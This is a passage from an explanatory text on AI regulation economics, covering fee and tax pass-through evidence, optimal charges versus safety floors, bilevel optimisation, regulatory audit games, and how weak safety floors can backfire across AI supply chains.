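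A lower fee may also attract more shops, which would make the chatbot more useful and increase what users are willing to pay. The users' price then rises further, but some users are still better off. *Fee Optimality in a Two-Sided Market* (Sullivan, 2025) discusses the see-saw effect, in which a force that lowers the fee on one side of a platform tends to raise it on the other.

US food-delivery platforms are a good test because they charge both restaurants and diners, and many cities changed the rules at different times. The leading platforms typically charged restaurants a 30 percent commission. By June 2021, more than 70 local governments, representing about 60 million people, had capped commissions, usually at 15 percent.

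*Price Controls in a Multi-Sided Market* (Sullivan, 2024) compares changes in places that adopted a cap with changes over the same period in places that did not, a method called *difference-in-differences*. Caps raised diners' fees by 7 to 20 percent, depending on the platform, and cut the platforms' sales by 7 percent. The share of restaurants on at least one platform rose by 3.9 percentage points. Diners also ordered more from restaurants directly, which made up for most of the lost sales.

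Besides those measured effects, the same paper reports an announced price, the $2.50 "Chicago Fee" that DoorDash added to each order in response to that city's cap. Going from 30 to 15 percent would cost a platform $4.50 on a $30 order, so the fee would recover slightly more than half. That is close to what linear demand predicts, although one fee in one city is weak evidence.

It is harder to measure whether diners and restaurants together gain from a cap, and Sullivan relies on simulation. In the later paper, caps of 15 percent lower total welfare, while caps of 23 to 30 percent raise it by at most $0.06 per order. The gain is $1.81 per order if diners' fees stay at their old level and commissions are cut until the platforms just break even. Much of the difference comes from the see-saw, because a platform that cannot raise either fee has to absorb the loss.

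Li and Wang, in *Regulating Powerful Platforms*, also found that caps led to higher delivery fees, but their results for restaurants differ from Sullivan's. In their data, independent restaurants in capped cities lost orders, revenue and profit, while chains gained orders and revenue. In Sullivan's simulations, restaurants as a whole earn more under a cap. Exemptions for chains may explain much of the difference. The first cap, in San Francisco, covered independents but not chains, so a platform earned more from an order at a chain, and Li and Wang found that platforms became less likely to recommend independents once caps were in place. Sullivan simulates caps without an exemption for chains and doesn't model recommendation algorithms.

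The developer in the running example cannot steer customers between firms, but a real AI platform that recommends products or routes requests to outside firms can. If a regulator caps what only some of those firms pay, it should expect the platform to send customers to the others.

The law can also influence which group the platform charges. Platforms usually charge less to the group that is more sensitive to price, and put fees where buyers are least likely to notice them. Tremblay and Mummalaneni (2026), in *Regulatory Incidence and Platform Fee Architecture*, argue that regulation has become a third influence on this choice in the United States.

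### Taxes and commissions on revenue

Governments and app stores often take a percentage of revenue instead of a fixed sum per unit. If they take a share *r*, the developer keeps (1 − *r*)*p* on each sale, and its best price is the one it would choose if its serving cost rose from 0.2 to 0.2/(1 − *r*). A 3 percent tax therefore has the same effect on the price as raising the serving cost to 0.206, which increases the price by half a percent, from 0.600 to 0.603. If serving a customer cost nothing, the price would not change, because the price that maximises revenue also maximises 97 percent of revenue.

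Amazon's response to digital services taxes is a real example of a price response. Langenmayr and Muddasani (2025), in *Navigating the Amazon*, studied what Amazon charged outside sellers for storing, packing and delivering their goods between December 2017 and February 2022. In that period France, Italy and Spain began to collect a 3 percent tax on such fees and Britain a 2 percent tax, while Germany had none. On average, each percentage point of tax raised the fees by 0.5 percent. The estimates by country were 2.5 percent for France, 2.4 for Spain, 6.8 for Britain and 1.6 for Italy, though the Italian estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In a revised version with the same title, Langenmayr and Muddasani (2026) put the rise at roughly the amount of the tax in most countries.

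A single seller facing linear demand would raise its price by no more than about half the tax rate, even if serving costs took up nearly all of its revenue. For France and Spain that limit would be 1.5 percent, so linear demand seems to understate the response. The British figure is harder to believe, because Amazon attributed 2 percent to the tax in its own price list. Germany was also the only one of the five countries that never had such a tax, so the estimate could include anything else that raised British fees relative to German ones.

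Langenmayr and Muddasani had a better comparison for shop prices, because the tax applied to fees from outside sellers but not to Amazon's own sales. They compared the prices both charged for the same product and found that outside sellers' prices rose by 0.8 to 2.6 percent relative to Amazon's, depending on the country. In France, Spain and Britain, buyers paid more than one extra euro or pound for each euro or pound of tax that Amazon owed. In France and Spain, where the law restricts changes to the prices of new books, the tax had no effect on book prices but other goods became more expensive, which makes it more likely that the tax caused the increases.

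Earlier theory suggested that Amazon might recover the tax from shoppers through Prime subscription fees, which would have been another see-saw. Langenmayr and Muddasani found only one change in those fees, in August 2022, which Amazon made in all five countries at once, including Germany, which had no such tax.

Tsai (2021), in *Incidence of Platform Fees*, found a much lower pass-through in the same marketplace. Amazon twice raised fees on some products but not others, and sellers passed on about 45 percent of the increase in seller fees to consumers. When the fee was on consumers, sellers bore at least 64 percent of it. One possible reason for the gap is that Tsai's sellers competed with similar goods whose fees had not gone up, whereas a national tax applies to every outside seller in the country.

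Apple, by contrast, lowered developers' costs in the European Union. In March 2024, in response to the EU's Digital Markets Act, it offered app developers terms that cut its standard commission from 30 to 20 percent. Choi (2025), in *What Happens to App Prices when Developers Pay Lower Commission Fees*, compared prices in the three months before and after each developer switched to the new terms, using 41 million transactions and about 21,000 products. Developers kept or raised the price of 91 percent of products. As a check, Choi looked at the developers who switched in September 2024. They cut 7 percent of prices around the switch, compared with 4 percent around September 2023.

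Apple paid for the study and has an interest in showing that its commissions do not raise prices. The design is also weaker than the others because it has one such check instead of a comparison group, and because developers chose whether to switch. Even so, the result is close to what theory predicts for a percentage commission, since one more download or subscription costs most app developers very little. In the running example, where serving costs are a third of revenue, the same cut from 30 to 20 percent would lower the price by just under 3 percent. AI developers spend much more on each request than a typical app maker, so a tax or commission on their revenue should affect prices more than Apple's did.

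### Announced surcharges for AI services

Price lists show what a company charges, but not how its prices would have changed without a rule. The Tax Foundation, a US research group, lists Apple, Amazon and Google among the companies that passed on Britain's digital services tax, and Google publishes the surcharges it adds to advertisements in countries with such taxes. But an announced surcharge can be far from the measured price change, as Langenmayr and Muddasani's estimates show. Amazon's price lists never mentioned Spain's tax, yet its Spanish fees rose by most of the amount of the tax.

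Some customers need their requests kept within a region for legal reasons, and AI developers publish surcharges for this. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, processing only in the United States costs 1.1 times the standard rate on recent models. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists the price of a million tokens of output from Claude Opus 5, as of August 31, as $25.00 with worldwide processing and $27.50 with US-only processing. The same output costs $30.00 on Amazon's separate cloud for US government work.

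OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list adds 10 percent for regional processing on models released since March 5, 2026. It also adds 10 percent for using endpoints approved under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. But OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* says residency comes at no extra cost with ChatGPT's Enterprise and Education plans. OpenAI may bear the cost there or include it in the subscription price.

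These figures don't measure pass-through because they don't include what regional processing costs the developer. If the developer in the running example added 10 percent to its price of 0.6, linear demand would imply that its serving cost had risen by 0.12, or 60 percent. If buyers instead always cut their use by 1.5 percent for each 1 percent increase in price, the same surcharge would imply a cost increase of only 0.02, or 10 percent. The cost may also have hardly changed, and customers who need regional processing may be willing to pay more. To find out, a regulator would have to ask developers for their costs or compare prices before and after a rule that applied to only some customers.

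## Working out the regulator's best rule

Once the regulator can predict the developer's response to every rule, it can write welfare as a function of the rule alone and choose the rule that maximizes it. In the running example, the best charge is less than half the harm each unit does, and a moderate safeguard floor produces more welfare than any charge.

### The best charge

The charge itself cancels out of welfare, because the government receives what the developer pays. The price cancels out too, since the developer receives what buyers pay. What remains is the value of the units to their buyers, minus the cost of serving them and the harm they do. If the developer sells *q* units, the keenest buyer values a unit at 1 and the last buyer at 1 − *q*, so the average value is 1 − *q*/2. Without safeguards, serving costs and harm come to 0.7 per unit, and welfare is

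*q*(1 − *q*/2) − 0.7*q* = 0.3*q* − *q*²/2.

Under a charge of *t*, the developer sells 0.4 − *t*/2 units. Putting that in place of *q* gives

welfare = 0.04 + 0.05*t* − *t*²/8.

The slope of this curve is 0.05 − *t*/4, which reaches zero at *t* = 0.2. The developer then charges 0.70 and sells 0.3 units. Consumer benefit is 0.045, profit 0.09, government revenue 0.06 and harm 0.15, so welfare is 0.045.

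The best charge is 0.2 per unit, less than the 0.5 of harm each unit does to outsiders. The price should be 0.70, which covers the production cost of 0.2 and the harm of 0.5. A monopolist already charges 0.60 and passes on half of any charge, so a charge of 0.2 raises its price to 0.70. The textbook advice is to charge for the full harm, which would be right if competition held the price down to cost. With a monopolist, any charge above 0.4 reduces welfare below the 0.04 that the public gets with no rule. A charge of 0.5 would push the price to 0.85 and cut welfare to 0.034.

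The best charge depends heavily on the shape of demand. If a 1 percent price rise always reduced use by 1.5 percent, the developer would charge three times its unit cost, and a charge of only 0.033 would raise the price to 0.70. A regulator that wrongly assumed linear demand would set a charge six times as large as needed.

### The best floor

Under a safeguard floor of *s*, the developer still charges 0.60 and sells 0.4 units, as long as it stays in the market. Consumer benefit is 0.08, profit is 0.16 − 0.2*s*² and harm is 0.2(1 − *s*). Adding these up gives

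welfare = 0.04 + 0.2*s* − 0.2*s*².

The slope is 0.2 − 0.4*s*, which is zero at *s* = 0.5, so the best floor is 0.5. Welfare is 0.04 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.09. The developer earns 0.11, which is more than the 0 it would get by withdrawing, so it accepts the rule.

Beyond 0.5, further safeguards cost more than the harm they prevent. Full safeguards would bring welfare back down to 0.04 even if the developer stayed in the market.

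| Rule | Price | Units sold | Safeguards | Profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.040 |
| Charge of 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| Charge of 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.034 |
| Charge of 0.5(1 − *s*) | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.033 | 0.057 |
| Charge of 0.27(1 − *s*) | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.077 | 0.066 |
| Floor of 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.110 | 0.090 |
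| Floor of 0.5, charge of 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.070 |

The floor raises welfare ten times as much as the best flat charge does, because it reduces harm without reducing use. A charge on the harm left after safeguards, 0.5(1 − *s*) per unit, falls in between. Its full rate is also too high for a monopolist, and the best rate is about 0.27(1 − *s*).

The last row shows a risk for governments with more than one regulator. Each rule is the best of its kind, but together they do worse than the floor alone. Once the floor has halved the harm, the ideal price is only 0.45, and the charge pushes the price further above it. The regulator would do better to pay the developer 0.3 per unit instead of charging it, which would raise welfare to 0.101. Few governments would want to subsidise a monopolist, though, and the welfare measure ignores the cost of raising the money.

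### Replacing the developer's problem with conditions

When the developer's response has a formula, the best method is to substitute it, as above, because this gives an exact answer and shows where the answer comes from. If no formula exists but a computer can find the response, the regulator can try many rules. This method produced the rate of 0.27. But with 100 levels for each of five instruments, there are 10 billion combinations to try.

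For larger problems, modellers often replace the developer's optimisation with conditions that its best choice must satisfy, called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker or *KKT conditions*. Call the floor *f*, and let the developer choose any *s* at or above it. The conditions use a *multiplier*, λ, which measures how much profit the developer would gain if the floor came down slightly. In the running example they are:

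- 1.2 − 2*p* = 0, so no small change in price would raise profit.
- λ = 0.4*s*, so the multiplier equals the cost of slightly more safeguards.
- λ(*s* − *f*) = 0, where neither factor is negative. Either the floor costs the developer nothing, or the developer does exactly what the floor requires.

The regulator then chooses *f*, *p*, *s* and λ together to maximise welfare, subject to these conditions, as if there were only one decision-maker. If λ = 0, then *s* = 0 and welfare is 0.04. If *s* = *f*, welfare is 0.04 + 0.2*f* − 0.2*f*², which again peaks at *f* = 0.5. The multiplier λ is 0.2 there, so raising the floor by 0.01 would reduce the developer's payoff by about 0.002.

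The method works only if the developer's best choice is the only one that satisfies the conditions. Schmidt (2026) explains in *A Gentle and Incomplete Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* that this usually requires the follower's problem to be convex. For a developer, that means roughly that if no small change would raise its profit, no large change would either.

A compute threshold violates this requirement. Take the developer from the threshold model with *A* = 1.4, and suppose that the duties cost 0.25. The developer wants to train a model at 1.96 times the threshold, but that would earn it 1.71, while stopping at the threshold earns 1.80, so it stops. The larger model still satisfies the KKT conditions, because no small change in its size would raise profit. A regulator using the KKT method could therefore count on safeguards for the larger model, even though the developer won't train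 it.

Even when the developer's problem is convex, the either-or condition, λ(*s* − *f*) = 0, makes the regulator's combined problem non-convex, and standard software for smooth problems often fails on it. The usual remedy is to add a variable *z* that can only be 0 or 1, and to require that λ ≤ *Mz* and *s* − *f* ≤ *M*(1 − *z*), where *M* is a number meant to be too large to restrict either quantity.

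If *M* is too small, the answer is wrong and no error message appears. With *M* = 0.1 in the running example, λ cannot exceed 0.1, so the floor cannot exceed 0.25, and the computer would report 0.25 as the best floor, with welfare of 0.078. Schmidt's lectures cite findings that rules of thumb for choosing *M* usually fail, and that checking a given *M* can be as hard as solving the original problem. Christoph Buchheim showed in 2023 that a valid *M* for linear problems can at least be computed quickly. Another method avoids *M* altogether. It drops the either-or conditions and solves what is left. If the solution violates a condition, the method tries that condition's two cases separately, and it repeats this until every condition holds or no remaining case can beat the best answer found.

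A subtler mistake is to put a constraint in the wrong player's problem. Suppose the regulator wants to keep total harm to no more than 0.1. If the limit is in the regulator's own problem, it can set a safeguard floor of 0.5, and the developer will sell 0.4 units. If the modeller puts the limit in the developer's problem instead, it becomes a legal cap on harm, which the developer can also meet by selling less. The developer would sell 0.26 units with safeguards of 0.24. Harm is 0.1 either way, but welfare is 0.064 under the cap and 0.09 under the floor. The developer would prefer the cap because its profit would be 0.13 instead of 0.11.

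Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt (2026), in *Linear and Mixed-Integer Bilevel Optimization*, treat the theory and the algorithms at book length.

### An audit game

In the model so far, the developer always obeys the floor. Enforcing the floor is a separate game, in which each side has a few possible actions and the regulator chooses how often to audit.

Suppose an audit costs the regulator 0.02. Cheating on safeguards saves the developer 0.05, but the developer pays a fine of 0.2 if an audit catches it. An audit stops the cheating before it does harm, while cheating that escapes audit does 0.1 of harm to society. The regulator counts only harm and the cost of audits, since a fine moves money from the developer to the government. The regulator's payoff comes first in each cell.

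| | Developer complies | Developer cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator audits** | −0.02, 0 | −0.02, −0.15 |
| **Regulator does not audit** | 0, 0 | −0.10, 0.05 |

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a method for games like this in 2006. It uses linear programs, which computers solve quickly. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums. As Conitzer describes it, for each action the developer could take, the regulator finds the audit probabilities that would make that action a best response and chooses the one that is best for itself. It then compares the results across actions and keeps the best one.

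Let *a* be the probability of an audit. A developer that cheats gets 0.05 − 0.2*a* on average, and one that complies gets 0. The two linear programs are:

- To induce compliance, maximise −0.02*a* subject to 0.05 − 0.2*a* ≤ 0. The constraint requires *a* to be at least 0.25. Audits cost money, so the regulator chooses exactly 0.25 and loses 0.005.
- To allow cheating, maximise −0.02*a* − 0.1(1 − *a*) subject to 0.05 − 0.2*a* ≥ 0. Now *a* can be at most 0.25. The regulator wants as many audits as possible, so it again chooses 0.25, but loses 0.08.

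The regulator should therefore commit to auditing 25 percent of the time and aim for compliance.

Without commitment, neither side can settle on a single action. If the developer always complied, the regulator would stop auditing, and the developer would start to cheat. In the only Nash equilibrium, both randomize. The regulator will randomize only if an audit costs as much as the harm it is expected to prevent. If the developer cheats with probability *c*, that means 0.02 = 0.1*c*, so the developer cheats 20 percent of the time. The developer will randomize only if *a* is 0.25.

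The audit rate is the same in both cases, but the regulator now loses 0.02 instead of 0.005. Audits account for 0.005 of that loss, and the other 0.015 is harm from undetected cheating. A committed regulator can avoid this harm by holding the rate slightly above 25 percent.

Higher fines do not solve this problem. If a developer caught cheating paid 0.5 instead of 0.2, a committed regulator would need to audit only 10 percent of the time, and its cost would fall to 0.002. Without commitment, the developer would still cheat 20 percent of the time, because that figure depends only on the regulator's payoffs. The regulator would audit less and more cheating would go undetected, so the regulator's total loss would still be 0.02.

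The programs become more useful when the developer has more ways to cheat. Suppose it can spend 0.01 on hiding the cheating, so that an audit finds it only half the time and otherwise fails to prevent the harm. Hidden cheating earns the developer 0.04 − 0.1*a*, so the program for compliance gains a second constraint, and the audit rate has to rise to 40 percent. The regulator's loss under compliance is then 0.008, compared with at best 0.092 if it allows open cheating and 0.088 if it allows hidden cheating, so compliance is still its best choice. An agency that planned only for open cheating would audit too little, and the developer would hide its cheating.

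### How hard the problem gets

When both players choose from a finite list of actions, the regulator solves one linear program for each of the follower's actions, and the total time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the payoff table. Trying out probabilities one by one is far slower. A regulator with ten possible actions that considered only whole percentages would have about 4 trillion mixtures to check. Predicting what would happen without commitment can also be harder, in theory, than working out what to commit to, because it requires finding a Nash equilibrium of the same table, and computer scientists have no polynomial-time method for that.

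The payoff table can itself become too large. A developer with 20 optional safeguards can combine them in about a million ways, and each combination would need its own program. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria of Large General-Sum Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2019) shows that some games of this size can still be solved quickly. In one, a tax agency taxes individual investments and can also promise relief to taxpayers who hold certain packages, such as solar panels with a battery. These promises can raise the agency's total revenue even though each one gives money away. The agency can compute its best scheme quickly if it can solve a simpler optimisation problem over the taxpayer's possible packages.

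Blum and colleagues also construct a game in which each player can easily find its best response, but even an approximately optimal commitment is hard to compute. So a regulator with a fast, accurate model of the developer may still be unable to find its best rule.

Regulation that unfolds over several stages is harder still. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) shows which cases are tractable. If the players take turns, see every earlier move and face no chance events, the leader can compute its best commitment in polynomial time. Adding chance events, such as accidents, makes the problem *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for solving it would also solve a vast class of problems for which no fast method is known. Letting both players move at once also makes the problem NP-hard. For games with turns and chance events,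 the paper provides fast approximations. The exact problem also becomes tractable if the leader can send the follower recommendations and coordinate its own moves with them. For example, an agency might commit in advance to how it will treat a developer that ignores its advice, then privately tell the developer which safeguard to build first.

Robert Jeroslow proved in 1985 that problems with continuous choices, such as prices and floors, are NP-hard even when every payoff and constraint is linear. One reason is that the follower's optimisation can turn a continuous choice into a yes-or-no choice. In Schmidt's example, the leader picks any *x* between 0 and 1, and the follower picks the largest *y* that exceeds neither *x* nor 1 − *x*. If the leader's problem requires *y* to be 0, then *x* must be 0 or 1. A linear problem with many such pairs can encode NP-hard problems about combinations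 of yes-or-no choices.

NP-hardness describes the worst cases, but the running example can be solved in a few lines. The difficulty matters in practice when a regulator wants to choose dozens of requirements together for many developers, because the regulator may have to accept an answer without proof that it is the best.

### Learning from responses

To use any of these methods, the regulator must know the developer's payoffs. A regulator that can only observe the developer's responses may still be able to experiment. In the running example, it could impose floors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in turn and estimate welfare each time from company accounts and incident records. The estimates would be 0.082, 0.090 and 0.082, which places the peak at 0.5 without any formula for the cost of safeguards.

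Experiments on a real industry are slow and expensive, so researchers mostly run them in simulation. *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) trains the leader by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. Each time the leader tries a policy, the simulated followers adapt to it, and the leader's score depends on what happens after they have adapted. In one test, the leader is a shopping platform that decides which sellers to display, without seeing their costs, while the sellers' own algorithms learn to set prices. The rules the platform learned raised consumer benefit by 8.4 percent compared with the best fixed price cap.

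The leader has to act the same way while the followers adapt as it does afterwards. Otherwise it could look strict while they adapt and relax once the score counts, which would not be a commitment. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also prove that a leader can learn in the wrong direction if it ignores how its policy shaped the followers' behaviour. In the audit game, every audit looks like a waste of 0.02 when the developer complies, so a naive learner would cut back on audits until the cheating returned.

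The leader's choice of rule also depends on when it starts measuring results. If it counts results from the period in which followers are still adapting, it may favour a rule that is worse in the long run. For example, a new floor could easily look bad in its first year, when the developer pays for safeguards that will prevent harm for several years.

Learning methods suit problems with many stages, many followers or no usable formulas. Simulated followers need not reach a best response, which is realistic, but the resulting rule is only as good as the model of how they adapt. Real developers may also behave differently in a trial if they expect its results to determine the permanent rule.

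### Checking a computed answer

The first check is for ties. At an audit rate of exactly 25 percent, the developer earns the same whether it complies or cheats, but the regulator loses 0.005 if it complies and 0.08 if it cheats. The linear programs and the KKT method both break ties in the regulator's favour, which here means treating the developer as compliant. A rate of 30 percent would add only 0.001 to the regulator's loss and would still deter cheating if cheating saved the developer up to 0.06 instead of 0.05.

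Software can create false ties because it accepts solutions that violate a constraint by a tiny amount. Schmidt gives a problem in which the follower has eight variables and a single best response to each choice by the leader. With a tolerance of one part in 100 million, the follower appears to have several. The software then sets one of the leader's two decisions at the wrong end of its range, and which one depends on how it breaks the apparent tie. The example depends on nonlinear constraints. For linear problems, Schmidt and his co-workers have shown that small errors in the constraints move the answer only slightly, as long as none of the leader's own constraints involves the follower's choice. That result doesn't cover a regulator with a hard target for harm or price, because meeting the target depends on what the developer chooses.

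Local optima are harder to detect. In a linear problem that Schmidt uses for teaching, the possible outcomes form two separate pieces. The leader's lowest cost is about 5.6 on one piece and 8.1 on the other. A search that starts on the second piece and moves in small steps will never leave it.

Compute thresholds can have the same effect. The developer with *A* = 1.4 will cross the threshold as long as the duties cost no more than 0.16. If they cost more, it trains a smaller model that is exempt from them. A regulator that tightens the duties gradually may stop at 0.16, because it would lose all the safeguards at once if it went further. But the smaller model might do less harm even without them, and the regulator would have to compare the two cases directly to find out. Starting the search from many points also helps, though it doesn't guarantee finding the best rule.

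Finally, the regulator should check how close its rule is to the point where the developer withdraws, which a plot of welfare against the floor will show. In the running example, welfare rises to 0.09 at a floor of 0.5, declines to 0.059 at 0.89, and then drops to 0. The KKT conditions for price and safeguards do not capture this drop, because they also hold at a floor of 0.9, where the developer would lose money by staying. The modeller has to add the participation constraint separately.

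The best floor is far from the drop only because the developer's best alternative is worth 0. If the alternative were worth 0.12, the developer would reject a floor of 0.5, which leaves it with 0.11. Lowering the floor to 0.44 would then reduce welfare by less than 0.001, while keeping it at 0.5 would lose the entire 0.09.

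## When the rule falls on a supply chain of several firms

In the running example, one developer builds the safeguards, pays for them and sells the product. Many AI products involve two firms. A company that sells software to summarise doctors' notes will probably start from a general model such as GPT or Claude, then adapt it with its own data and tests. Both firms can make the product safer, and a rule for one changes what the other does. A weak safety floor on the second firm can even make the product less safe than it would be with no rule.

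### Two firms share the work

Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari derive this result in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, which has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They call the maker of the general model the *generalist* and the firm that adapts it the *specialist*. Both follow the regulator, but the generalist moves before the specialist:

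1. The regulator announces a safety floor for the general model, for the finished product, or for both.
2. The generalist brings its model to a safety level *g*, at a cost of *c*₀*g*².
3. The specialist sees *g* and adds *d*, at a cost of *c*₁*d*².
4. The finished product earns *r*(*g* + *d*). The generalist receives a share δ of this revenue and the specialist receives the rest.

If either firm withdraws, both earn nothing. Safety in this model has no upper limit, unlike the share of harm prevented in the running example, and buyers pay for it. The two profits are:

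- generalist: δ*r*(*g* + *d*) − *c*₀*g*²
- specialist: (1 − δ)*r*(*g* + *d*) − *c*₁*d*²

Backward induction starts with the specialist. Without a rule, it adds safety until one more unit costs as much as it brings in, which happens at *d* = (1 − δ)*r*/(2*c*₁), whatever the generalist has done. Under a floor of *F* on the finished product, it adds the larger of that amount and the shortfall, *F* − *g*. It will fill the shortfall only if its share of the revenue covers the cost, which requires *g* to be at least *F* − √((1 − δ)*rF*/*c*₁).

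The generalist can foresee this, so it has two options worth considering. It can invest as if there were no floor on the specialist, choosing *g* = δ*r*/(2*c*₀). Or it can invest the minimum that meets its own floor and keeps the specialist in the market, and let the specialist do the rest. It picks whichever earns more, and withdraws if both would lose money.

### How a weak floor lowers safety

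Suppose *c*₀, *c*₁ and *r* all equal 1 and the firms split revenue equally. Without a rule, each contributes 0.25, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5. Each firm receives 0.25 and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which it already exceeds. This rule lets the generalist cut its own contribution to zero. The specialist then has to supply all 0.49, which costs it 0.240 out of revenue of 0.245, and it stays in the market for a profit of about 0.005. The generalist spends nothing and earns 0.245, and the product's safety falls to 0.49. Without the rule, if the generalist contributed nothing, the specialist would raise safety only to 0.25.

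The specialist can meet the floor alone up to *F* = 0.5, and a generalist that does nothing then earns half of *F*. This is more than 0.1875 when *F* is above 0.375. Floors below 0.375 therefore change nothing, but floors between 0.375 and 0.5 reduce safety, by as much as a quarter just above 0.375.

More generally, doing nothing saves the generalist δ²*r*²/(4*c*₀) and costs it δ*r* for each unit of safety lost. Floors therefore backfire over a range δ*r*/(4*c*₀) wide, provided the specialist can meet them alone. If the generalist received only 20 percent of revenue, only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 would backfire. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor backfires whenever both firms receive a share of revenue.

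| Floor | Generalist provides | Specialist adds | Finished safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 on the product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 on the product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 on the product | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the general model | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
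| 0.5 on the model, 1 on the product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict floor on the product alone raises safety but leaves the specialist with no profit. The generalist does just enough to keep the specialist from leaving, so any mistake about the specialist's costs could drive the specialist out and keep the product from being made.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the weak floor to a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers can relax their own checks because they know the restaurants must inspect everything.

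The firms might try to avoid the problem by agreeing on a new split once they know the rule. Laufer and colleagues simulated three standard ways of bargaining and found that some floors backfired under each. With the numbers above, if the firms choose the split that maximises their joint profit, bargaining narrows the range of floors that backfire to about 0.44 to 0.5. Under a floor of 0.40, they would cut the generalist's share to just under 40 percent, so that it no longer gains by doing nothing, and safety would stay at 0.5. Under a floor of 0.49, they would raise its share to 88 percent, so that it has to provide half the safety to keep the specialist in the market. Safety would still fall to 0.49, and the specialist would want a payment up front because it would earn nothing afterwards.

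### Why both firms can gain from a rule

Floors of 0.5 on the general model and 1 on the finished product double safety and raise each firm's profit from 0.1875 to 0.25. A single company that owned both firms would choose the same levels. Separate firms choose lower levels because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half the revenue that work creates.

Suppose they agree, without a rule, to contribute 0.5 each. The generalist's profit comes first in each cell:

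| | Specialist adds 0.5 | Specialist adds 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Generalist provides 0.5** | 0.250, 0.250 | 0.125, 0.313 |
| **Generalist provides 0.25** | 0.313, 0.125 | 0.188, 0.188 |

Each firm earns 0.0625 more by contributing 0.25, whatever the other does. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. The specialist moves last and would break the agreement. The generalist expects that and breaks it first. A rule that binds both firms prevents this, so each would pay up to 0.0625 to have it. This may be one reason some firms ask for regulation.

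Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device for this reason. Their argument depends on the model's restriction that firms can only contract over how to divide revenue. A contract that named the two safety levels would work just as well as the floors. A court would have to measure safety to enforce that contract, but a regulator also has to measure it to enforce the floors. Regulation therefore has an advantage only if the regulator can measure safety better than a court, or if one rule is cheaper than separate contracts with thousands of specialists. Both seem plausible, but the model assumes the advantage without explaining it.

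### How far the backfiring result carries over

A floor cannot backfire if the market would supply no safety without it, as in the running example. The danger of backfiring is greater for products like the travel agency's chatbot, whose owner wants a safer model.

Laufer and colleagues also let both firms invest in performance as well as safety. They prove that some weak floor still backfires whenever the firms would have invested in both without a rule. If safety work makes performance much more expensive, the firms may invest only in performance without a rule, so a floor can't reduce safety.

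The model treats the two firms' safety work as interchangeable, but in practice it often isn't. Laufer notes in Fast Company Middle East that, in the medical example, the software company can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the general AI model, and that model's maker can't anticipate every clinical use. Giving the specialist higher costs captures part of this difference, but even if its safety work cost four times as much, floors between about 0.19 and 0.31 would still backfire. In the model, the specialist also can't make the product less safe, but researchers have found that adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards.

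The regulator in this model has no aims of its own, and its floors are set from outside the game. A regulator that cared about safety and correctly predicted the firms' responses would never choose a floor that backfires, because having no rule would be better. A backfiring floor is therefore a mistake, but an easy one to make. Suppose the market would supply safety of 0.50 without a rule, but the regulator believes it would supply 0.40 and requires 0.45. Safety falls to 0.45, and the regulator thinks its rule raised it. To avoid this error, the regulator would have to measure safety before announcing anything, and even then the firms may already be reacting to rumours of a rule.

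The model also assumes that penalties are certain and prohibitive, but the harm can occur under weak enforcement too. Suppose a specialist that misses the floor can still sell and expects to pay only 0.01, about 5 percent of its unregulated profit. Under a floor of 0.49, the generalist would cut its contribution to 0.14 instead of zero, because the specialist would rather pay the penalty than fill a larger gap. Safety would still be 0.49, and the range of floors that backfire would hardly change. The benefit of the two stricter floors requires much stronger enforcement. Once the generalist has provided 0.5, the specialist gains 0.0625 by breaking the rule and adding only 0.25, so it must expect to lose at least 0.0625, a quarter of its profit, for doing so.

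The EU's AI Act places duties on both the makers of general-purpose AI models and the companies that build applications. If the game-theoretic model is correct, this is the right structure. That does not establish that the duties are set at the right levels, and Laufer says in Fast Company Middle East that the model does not measure any existing law.

### A provider that sells to two rivals

The specialist in that model has no competitors, and the firms split revenue in fixed proportions. Qian and colleagues instead study a provider that sets prices for two rival firms. Their example is legal software, where Harvey and Thomson Reuters both built assistants on OpenAI's models. The provider charges each firm for *fine-tuning* (training the general model further on the firm's own data) and for *inference* (running the finished model for customers).

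1. The provider sets a price *p*F for each unit of data used in fine-tuning and a price *p*I for each use of the model.
2. Each firm chooses an amount of data *V*, which raises its product's quality by *V*. Preparing the data costs the firm *c*V*V*², and the computing costs the provider *c*F*V*².
3. The firms see each other's quality and set their prices.
4. Customers buy. With equal prices and qualities, each firm sells 1 − price + quality. A firm loses θp further sales for each unit by which its price exceeds its rival's, and gains θq for each unit by which its quality is higher.

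Each firm earns its price minus *p*I on every sale and pays for fine-tuning and data preparation. The provider collects both fees and pays for the computing.

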